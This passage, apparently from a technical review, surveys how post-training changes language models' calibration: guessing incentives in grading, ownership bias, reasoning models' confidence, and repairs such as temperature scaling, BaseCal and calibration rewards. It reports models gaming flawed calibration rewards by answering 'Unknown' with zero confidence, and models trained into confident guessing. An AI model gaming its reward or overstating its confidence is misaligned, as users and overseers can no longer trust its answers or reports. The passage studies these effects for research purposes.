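| Object counting | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Ordinary PPO raised the sum on every set, but only by 0.002 to 0.018. For the version in the last column, the researchers kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. Stated confidence rose almost to the maximum on every set, and its AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, meaning it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

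This is good evidence that a biased reward model can ruin the calibration of stated confidence when training prompts ask for a confidence score. It also suggests that the effect on an ordinary assistant is smaller, because most of its training prompts don't ask for one. The supervised model already stated confidence of around 0.9 or more on most sets before PPO began, so the reward model can't be the only source of the overconfidence.

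### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace a related problem to benchmarks whose scoring favours guessing over "I don't know". If developers use these scores to train or select models, post-training will teach the models to guess.

The formula for reward maximization shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model declines half the questions in some difficult group and guesses on the rest, and its guesses are right 20% of the time. We can treat guessing and declining as two actions. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.2 more on average than declining. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^2$, and the model will decline only 12% of these questions. If a wrong answer instead earns −1, a guess earns −0.6 on average, and a model with the same knowledge will decline 99.8% of them.

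Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to penalize confident errors more than admissions of ignorance. They argue from incentives and do not measure how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from grading.

Some evaluators now track this behaviour with a guess rate. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. A high guess rate is a good reason to be wary of a model's unsupported answers, but the rate measures willingness to abstain, not calibration, because it does not take the model's confidence into account.

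Two invented models show that good calibration and a low guess rate don't always go together. The first answers all 100 questions on a test. It states 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guess rate is 100% because it never declines. The second model declines the 50 harder questions and answers the rest with 99% confidence, getting 45 right and 5 wrong. Its guess rate is 9% (5 wrong answers out of 55 questions it either got wrong or declined), but it is overconfident by 0.09 because only 90% of its answers are right. A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero, but it would be useless.

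Post-training can change how often a model guesses just by shifting the confidence threshold below which it declines to answer. To test whether the model's confidence has become more accurate, evaluators need to collect a probability for every answer, including those the model would normally decline to give.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Post-training also teaches a model to play the assistant in a conversation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this role affects its confidence. They gave six instruct models a question and a proposed answer, putting the answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked each model how likely the answer was to be right, using P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

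On MMLU, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for the percentage and 27 for the phrases. The paper's summary gives the difference as "up to 26%", but it reached 46 points for individual models. The average differences were smaller on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, ranging from 8 to 20 points. GPT-5.2 also showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on MMLU.

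The researchers call this ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, should instead have made them more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats its own answer as likely to be right because it would otherwise have given a different one.

The MMLU experiment does not quite test that explanation. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model had not chosen at least three of them. The prompts also differed in wording as well as speaker. One asked about "your answer", while the other asked about "the answer" and introduced the question as one that came with an answer. The results show that presenting an answer as the model's own raises confidence, but they do not separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the wording.

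The bias suggests an easy remedy, copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence. This needs no training or access to the model's internals. The table gives the average ECE over the six models on MMLU.

| Version and presentation | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruct, answer as the model's own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
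| Instruct, answer as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer closes about half the calibration gap between the instruct and base models for P(True) and most of it for percentages. With phrases, the instruct models end up better calibrated than the base models. The improvement is real, but ECE is easy to improve on this test because only one in four proposed answers is right. Anything that lowers confidence across the board will lower ECE, and a model that always said 25% would have an ECE of zero.

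The Brier score is a stricter check. That constant forecaster would score 0.188. With the answer in the user's message, the instruct models average 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only the phrases do better than the constant forecaster, and only slightly.

The models' confidence was also inconsistent across the four options. Exactly one option can be right, so the four confidence values should add up to 100%. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the values added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answers as the user's lowered the average totals to between 135% and 243%, still well above 100%.

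### Developers rarely report calibration

Only OpenAI could make the GPT-4 comparison, because it required the base model's probabilities. Few other developers have published calibration results. In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine models or model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reports calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense intended the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

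When developers don't report how post-training changed a model's calibration, others can measure the change for most open models, as the experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma show. For closed models, they can measure the calibration of the released model, for example by asking it for percentages, but they can't tell how much calibration it lost in post-training or at which stage. Reporting this would take developers little extra work, since most of the benchmarks they already run mark each answer right or wrong.

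## How step-by-step reasoning changes calibration

Reasoning models are post-trained to write a long chain-of-thought before they answer. Researchers can measure such a model's confidence at three points, each useful for a different decision. Confidence before the reasoning indicates how likely the model is to solve the problem, so a system can send hard problems to a stronger model. Confidence during the reasoning indicates whether the current attempt is going wrong and should be stopped. Confidence after the answer indicates how likely that answer is to be right, so a system that has collected several answers can give more weight to the more confident ones.

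*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about an answer given the reasoning that produced it, and the two can differ widely.

### When the reasoning has settled the answer

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. In 100 invented attempts, 60 end with 67. Another 30 forget to subtract the numbers divisible by both and end with 83, and 10 subtract 17 by mistake and end with 66. In every attempt, the final number has a token probability of 0.99, because the line before it already contains the sum. The model's overall probability for 67 averages over all the lines of reasoning $r$ it might write:

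$$P(67 \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(67 \mid q, r) \approx 0.60 \times 0.99 + 0.40 \times 0 \approx 0.6$$

The 0.99 is a good forecast of the next token, but a single attempt is right only 60% of the time, and the attempts that end with 83 look just as certain. The agreement of 0.60 fits a single attempt well. (It may be too low for the answer that wins a vote, as with the weak pluralities of base models.)

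Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model answered 3 inches instead of 2 both with and without reasoning, but the probability it gave the wrong answer rose as the reasoning converged on it. Reasoning usually raised accuracy but made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable confidence signal and often became more reliable.

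The same saturation appears in text-only mathematics. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open instruct and reasoning models on three sets of word problems. (ICML 2026 lists what appears to be the same study as *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*.) On GSMHard, the hardest set, Qwen3-8B in thinking mode got 81.0% of the problems right, and its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.190. This ECE equals the model's error rate, so the model gave practically every answer, right or wrong, a probability of 1.

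Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response instead lowered ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE of the average was only 0.053 on GSM8K, where accuracy was 82%, but 0.457 on GSMHard, where accuracy was 35%. These figures imply an average token probability between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K and about 0.81 on GSMHard. The average hardly changed while accuracy fell by more than half, so some of the improvement in ECE is luck: the average was calibrated on GSM8K mainly because accuracy there happened to be close to the usual level of token probabilities. The average still carries some information about correctness, since it tended to rise over the course of responses that ended correctly and fall in those that did not.

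Ma and colleagues also kept the reasoning fixed and switched off random parts of the network on each of several passes, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. A score based on how much the answer's probabilities varied between passes had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models, between 0.028 and 0.188. But they tuned the dropout rate separately for each model and question set, an advantage the other measures did not have.

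### How reasoning can help

Reasoning can also give a model evidence it lacked at the start. A model that has reached an answer of 83 may notice that it counted 6 twice and correct itself, or it may stay unsure and say so. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a trivia question whose answer is Cleisthenes. The model's stated confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him, although its answer never changed.

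"Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence" compares six reasoning models with their instruct counterparts on six question sets and reports that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. Two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the results, which must be a copying error. Leaving one of them out gives 27 of 30, so the conclusion still holds. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about as accurate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (73% against 72%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the instruct model.

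Yoon and colleagues edited the R1-Distill model's reasoning to find out which part mattered, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. The table gives the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning supplied | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
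| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning worsened the confidence estimates most. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers by confidence, so those phrases seem to affect the level of stated confidence more than how informative it is. Instruct models also improved when the prompt included three examples of such reasoning, which suggests that the benefit comes from the reasoning text and not only from the training.

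### Results by task type

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model built on the same base models: instruct models, models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, and models given reinforcement learning after that fine-tuning. The table shows the stated confidence of the 32-billion-parameter versions. Each cell gives values for the instruct, fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models, in that order.

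| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10%, 66%, 51% | 0.752, 0.240, 0.183 | 0.695, 0.813, 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 39%, 63%, 64% | 0.411, 0.217, 0.174 | 0.603, 0.798, 0.790 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 43%, 73%, 85% | 0.472, 0.152, 0.074 | 0.556, 0.777, 0.876 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 5%, 7%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702, 0.624 | 0.615, 0.611, 0.615 |
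| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | 35%, 36%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483, 0.442 | 0.732, 0.769, 0.789 |

On the reasoning tasks, most of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. If all the calibration error on AIME was overconfidence, average stated confidence was 0.85 in the instruct model and 0.90 in the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned model was no more cautious but solved many more problems. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that reasoning improved the confidence itself. Accuracy does not explain the improvement from reinforcement learning on AIME, because the model trained with it solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned one but had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

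On factual questions, fine-tuning made ECE worse and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it started. Across the two factual sets, the instruct model declined to answer 2,492 questions, the fine-tuned model 76 and the model after reinforcement learning 63. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that small reasoning models are less aware of what they don't know. But these models started from the base version, so they may have had less training in when to decline. Reasoning models don't always decline less often, since OpenAI's o1 declined more often than GPT-4o in an earlier test that Zeng and colleagues cite. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than the small reasoning models, declined less often than DeepSeek-V3 but had a lower ECE on every set, including SimpleQA (0.324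 against 0.515).

### More thinking on the same question

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could think. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Every answer in that group is wrong, so the increase is simply an increase in stated confidence. (The group leaves out the questions that extra thinking corrected, so it shows the harm without the benefit.)

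*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) similarly found that larger thinking budgets made models more overconfident, relative to human experts, about statements on climate science. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) seems to find the opposite on tasks with several solutions, where longer reasoning chains went with lower confidence and better calibration. Zeng and colleagues found that both confidence and accuracy were lower after longer chains. These correlations probably reflect difficulty, because models write more on problems they find hard. Unlike the experiments with budgets, they don't show what happens when a model thinks longer about the same problem. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve.

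Reviewing a model's reasoning can improve calibration more than having the model reason for longer. Mei and colleagues gave a model's finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to find flaws. This reduced the overconfidence of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but increased Claude's.

### Signals during the reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning into pieces that each contained one such intermediate answer. They then trained a small probe on the hidden states at the end of each piece to predict whether the answer was right.

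For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03. When trained on MATH and tested on AIME, it still ranked answers fairly well (AUROC 0.76), but its ECE was 0.28. On logic puzzles, its AUROC was only 0.67, even when it was trained on the same kind of puzzle. Some of the signal was available early. A probe that read the hidden state a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning was 14 points less accurate than the best probe, which reached 79%.

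Zhang and colleagues then stopped the model at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85. This used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use. But the probe's score may partly reflect how easy the problem is, and on easy problems the first answer is usually right anyway. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave lower accuracy for the same number of tokens, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

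### One model trained in three ways

The best moment may depend on how the model learned to reason. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning used correct solutions written by a larger teacher model. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

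Their confidence score is the average negative log probability of the $k$ likeliest next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in \text{top } k} \ln p(v)$$

The score is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. Because the score is not a probability, the study tests ranking, although the study uses the word "calibration".

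The table has one test for each moment. The first measures how well the first token's distribution alone predicts which MATH500 problems the model would solve, scored by AUROC. The second compares accuracy on AIME 2024 when all attempts are completed with accuracy when low-confidence attempts are stopped early to save 70% of the tokens. The third compares a vote among all answers with a vote among the most confident tenth, averaged over four benchmarks.

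| Training | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy | After: accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.613 | – | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.580 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.255 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.734 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the distilled model gives the best signal before reasoning, the supervised fine-tuned model during reasoning, and the reinforcement-learning model after reasoning. The last result stands out most because filtering by confidence appreciably helped only the reinforcement-learning model. Late in its reasoning, the distilled model became more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones, so filtering kept the wrong answers.

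The reinforcement-learning model's early confidence is informative, although Li and colleagues call it uninformative. Its AUROC was 0.255, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, because the model's first token was more predictable on the problems it went on to fail. A developer with some graded answers could detect this pattern and reverse the score, which would give an AUROC of 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's.

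Li and colleagues also tried using confidence only from the part of the reasoning where it had been reliable on AIME 2024, which raised the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning model's vote to 63.5%. Using this method for early stopping requires knowing how far through its reasoning the model is, which a live system would have to guess. The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model and only mathematics, and each AIME set has 30 problems.

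### How far task type explains the disagreements

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two recent models for a percentage before they solved a problem and again when shown their finished answer.

| Model | Questions | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
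| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Task type explains part of the pattern. ECE barely changed on trivia questions, where reasoning adds little evidence about the answer. On mathematics, both models were better calibrated after reasoning, Claude by a wide margin. But on logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's ECE fell sharply while Claude's rose, so reasoning does not always improve calibration, even on tasks that need it.

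The clearest conflict is between Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues. The divide between facts and mathematics doesn't explain it either, because both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on factual questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated than the instruct model on TriviaQA but worse on SimpleQA. The prompts differed, but Yoon and colleagues got similar results with several ways of asking for confidence, so the questions' difficulty is the more likely cause. In their tests, the reasoning model used more confidence levels than the instruct model but rarely went below 55%. That range suits TriviaQA, where the model is right 73% of the time, but even 55% is far too high for SimpleQA, where most of its answers are wrong.

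The choice of confidence measure explains other apparent conflicts. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning made answer-token probabilities less well calibrated, while Yoon and colleagues found that it improved the calibration of stated confidence. These findings are compatible because the two measures can differ within a single response. In the counting example, a model could write "83" with a token probability of 0.99 and then state a confidence of 60%.

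## Whether lost calibration can be recovered

Trying to repair a model's calibration also shows what post-training did to it. Post-training may change only the scale of the confidence scores, so that, for example, answers scored 0.9 are now right 60% of the time. In that case, right answers still tend to score higher than wrong ones, so applying one formula to every score can correct the scale. If post-training has scrambled the order of the scores, no such formula can restore it.

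A low ECE after the repair doesn't show which of these happened, because even a constant score can have an ECE of zero. A better test uses AUROC, the Brier score, or a calibration curve that follows the diagonal over a wide range of scores.

### One temperature for every question

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, $\tau$. This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Developers usually choose the $\tau$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of graded answers.

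Suppose an instruct model gives four options probabilities of 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, but is right only 60% of the time when it is this confident. With a temperature of $\tau = 2.5$, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the model still picks the same answer.

Reinforcement learning can do damage that a temperature reverses exactly. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the trained probabilities are proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. If the reward happens to favour answers that the starting model already found likely, so that $r(a) = c \ln \pi_0(a)$, then

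$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)^{1 + c/\beta}$$

and a temperature of $1 + c/\beta$ restores the original probabilities.

Other rewards damage calibration in ways that a temperature can't undo. Suppose there are two possible answers and training adds 2 to the log odds of the likelier one on every question. A confidence of 0.60 on one question becomes 0.92, and a confidence of 0.90 on another becomes 0.985. A temperature of 5.9 brings the 0.92 back to 0.60, but it lowers the 0.985 to 0.67. The two confidences are still in the right order, and subtracting 2 from the log odds would restore both. But if training adds 4 on the first question and 1 on the second, the confidences become 0.99 and 0.96, and no rescaling of the scores can correct their order.

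In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's calibration looked very poor at first, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on all three evaluations they show. Uninformative scores could not have produced calibration curves close to the diagonal, so much of the ranking must have survived RLHF. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't repair.

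Newer models give much more extreme confidence scores, but even tiny differences between the scores can still show which answers are more likely to be right. Xie, Liu and Yao sorted Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups the average confidence rounded to 1.000, yet accuracy rose steadily from 65% in the least confident of the nine to 99.7% in the most confident.

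### Why one temperature may not be enough

A temperature fitted to ordinary text may do little to calibrate a model's answers. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, fitted a temperature to the Alpaca GPT-4 dataset of instructions and responses, but this lowered the ECE of Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They point out that few tokens in a typical response state facts or answers, so the other tokens largely determine the fitted temperature.

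One remedy adds a small layer that reads the model's last hidden state and predicts a separate temperature for each token. During training, the layer learns to raise the probability of the reference token when the model's top choice is right, and to spread probability evenly over the vocabulary when it is wrong. This lowered the ECE on MMLU to 0.125, although the training data was unrelated to MMLU.

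The method gives each question its own temperature, so it can improve or worsen how answers to different questions rank by confidence. For Llama 2 7B Chat on MMLU, the Brier score improved from 0.313 to 0.227. For the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061 but the Brier score stayed at 0.200, so discrimination probably worsened somewhat as calibration improved.

Even a temperature fitted to graded answers from one task can fail on another. Suppose a model's confidence averages 0.90 on both an easy and a hard set of questions, but its accuracy is 75% on the easy set and 45% on the hard one. A temperature that lowers the average confidence to 0.75 suits the easy set but leaves the model overconfident by 0.30 on the hard one. One temperature works for both only if the model's original confidence falls by the right amount as questions get harder.

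*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much calibration worsens when a temperature is fitted on one set of questions and used on another. Across four sets of free-text questions, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 0.089 higher on average than when the temperature was fitted on the same set. The largest increase among the paper's three models was 0.216.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

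BaseCal, which Tan, Yang and colleagues presented at the ACL 2026 conference, takes the confidence from the base model and needs no graded answers. The instruct model writes an answer as usual. The base model then reads the question and this answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

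This version, BaseCal-ReEval, requires running two models. BaseCal-Proj avoids that by training a linear map between them:

1. Both models read the same questions and answers, and the researchers record their final-layer hidden states at each token.
2. They fit a matrix and an offset that turn the instruct model's hidden state into a close approximation of the base model's.
3. In use, only the instruct model runs. The map converts its hidden states, and the base model's output layer turns them into probabilities for the tokens of the answer.

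The instruct model still generates its answers from its original hidden states, so the answers do not change. The researchers fit the map on up to 10,000 questions from each dataset.

The experiments used instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B on MMLU and four free-text datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions, and SQuAD without its passages. The table gives ECE for Llama. The temperature in the last row was fitted on graded answers from the same dataset, which gave it an advantage.

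| Confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model's own probabilities | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| Temperature fitted to graded answers | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

According to the paper, BaseCal reduces ECE by an average of 42.9% with ReEval and 35.3% with Proj, compared with the best unsupervised baselines. The 42.9% matches a comparison between ReEval, which had an average ECE of 0.164, and stated confidence, which had the lowest average ECE (0.287) of the baselines that the researchers ran on all five datasets. Compared with the best baseline for each model and dataset, the average reduction is about 30%.

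BaseCal also worked on larger models. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on TriviaQA, ReEval lowered ECE from 0.209 to 0.044. For OLMo 2, whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training, Proj lowered ECE on TriviaQA to 0.058 or less at every stage.

The remaining errors on the harder sets are large, and averaging token probabilities may be one cause. If the base model gives "James" a probability of 0.08 and then "Monroe" 0.90, the whole answer has a probability of 0.07, but the average is 0.49. Once an unlikely first name is in the context, the surname is easy to predict, so a wrong answer can get a fairly high score.

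The results suggest that post-training left most of the confidence information in place. The instruct model's hidden states probably still contain the base model's probabilities, since a linear map can recover them so well. The Brier scores on TriviaQA also support this. For Llama, the instruct model's own probabilities scored 0.170 after temperature scaling and the base model's scored 0.172 on the same answers, so the base model's probabilities were no more informative.

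### When the two models disagree

BaseCal uses the base model only to score the instruct model's answer. If the instruct model writes "James Monroe" and the base model favours "Thomas Jefferson", the confidence score is the one the base model gives to "James Monroe", which is usually low. When the instruct model is wrong, a low score flags an error that the instruct model's own confidence might miss.

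The low score is misleading when post-training has taught the instruct model to give a better answer. Suppose the base model gives its second choice a probability of 0.3 on many questions, and that second choice is right 30% of the time. If the instruct model is more likely to pick the second choice when it is right, the answers it picks this way will be right more than 30% of the time, and BaseCal will be underconfident. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it predicts calibration only for the base model's most likely answer.

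Tan, Yang and colleagues explain that an earlier method, DACA, fits a temperature that brings the instruct model's probabilities close to the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same option. This largely restricts it to multiple-choice questions, because two models rarely write identical free-text answers.

On MMLU, ReEval had lower Brier scores than DACA for all three models (0.147 against 0.180 for Llama, for example), but its ECE was only slightly lower. The base model's scores therefore ranked the answers better than the instruct model's rescaled scores did. Post-training may have destroyed some information about these questions. But ReEval also adds a second model's assessment whenever the models disagree, which could improve the ranking even if nothing had been lost. The published averages can't separate these explanations because they combine questions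 on which the models agree and disagree.

BaseCal has not been tried on reasoning models. Using the base model to score an answer after a long chain-of-thought might not help, because the same reasoning would be in its input and it could assign the conclusion as high a probability as the reasoning model does.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also change the reward so that reinforcement learning does not damage calibration in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that outcome. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

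$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q = p$, so for any answer, the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16 on average.

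The weight of the confidence penalty relative to the reward for correctness matters. With a squared-error penalty alone, a model can earn the maximum reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. If correctness is also rewarded but the squared error counts double, honest confidence earns $p(2p-1)$. This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so the model still does better on hard questions by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A log-loss penalty has a similar problem at any fixed weight, because it has no upper limit.

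Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models do learn these tricks. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct after training with four rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed at random. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
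|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models trained with unsafe rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double weight did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A reward that mixes squared error and log loss is safe according to the theory, but it lowered accuracy on the easier problems in the second set from 53% to 33%.

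Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on a similar version of HotpotQA, once with the ordinary reward and once with their own. They tested both models on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Model and confidence measure | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
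| Ordinary reward, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the calibration reward was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as the model trained with the ordinary reward (62.1% against 63.0%). The ordinary-reward model's stated confidence had an ECE equal to its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% almost every time. Its token probabilities still ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than the calibration-reward model's stated confidence did. Ordinary training had therefore not destroyed the ranking on HotpotQA, though the model's stated confidence did not reflect it.

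The base model's stated confidence was also poor, so the improvement in this experiment doesn't recover lost calibration. Training began from the base model, so the experiment shows how to avoid damage rather than how to repair it. Tan, Lin and colleagues started from instruct models, and their Qwen2.5 model became well calibrated on mathematics with the same reward. A newer variant, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

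The same approach is harder to apply to token probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned responses per question from three Qwen3 models. In 95% to 99.9% of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning can only favour responses that the model produces, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence. The researchers therefore changed the training to adjust the answer token's probability directly, which lowered ECE by up to 0.09 while keeping accuracy about the same.

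### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

Xie, Liu and Yao compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO and DPO. Their supervised fine-tuning was also a repair, because the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. It raised the model's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. They did not try to repair the models they had trained with GRPO and DPO.

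The 35,000 training examples came from the training portions of the test benchmarks. For mathematics and trivia, the model was trained on its own correct responses, which protected its abilities. Training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Rescaling alone could not have raised AUROC, so the tuned model either used its information better or had learned something new about these tasks. The study did not test the base model, so it can't show whether tuning restored the original calibration. Tuning was still useful in practice, because on TriviaQA the model could get 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up every question by looking up only the 58% with confidence below 0.7.

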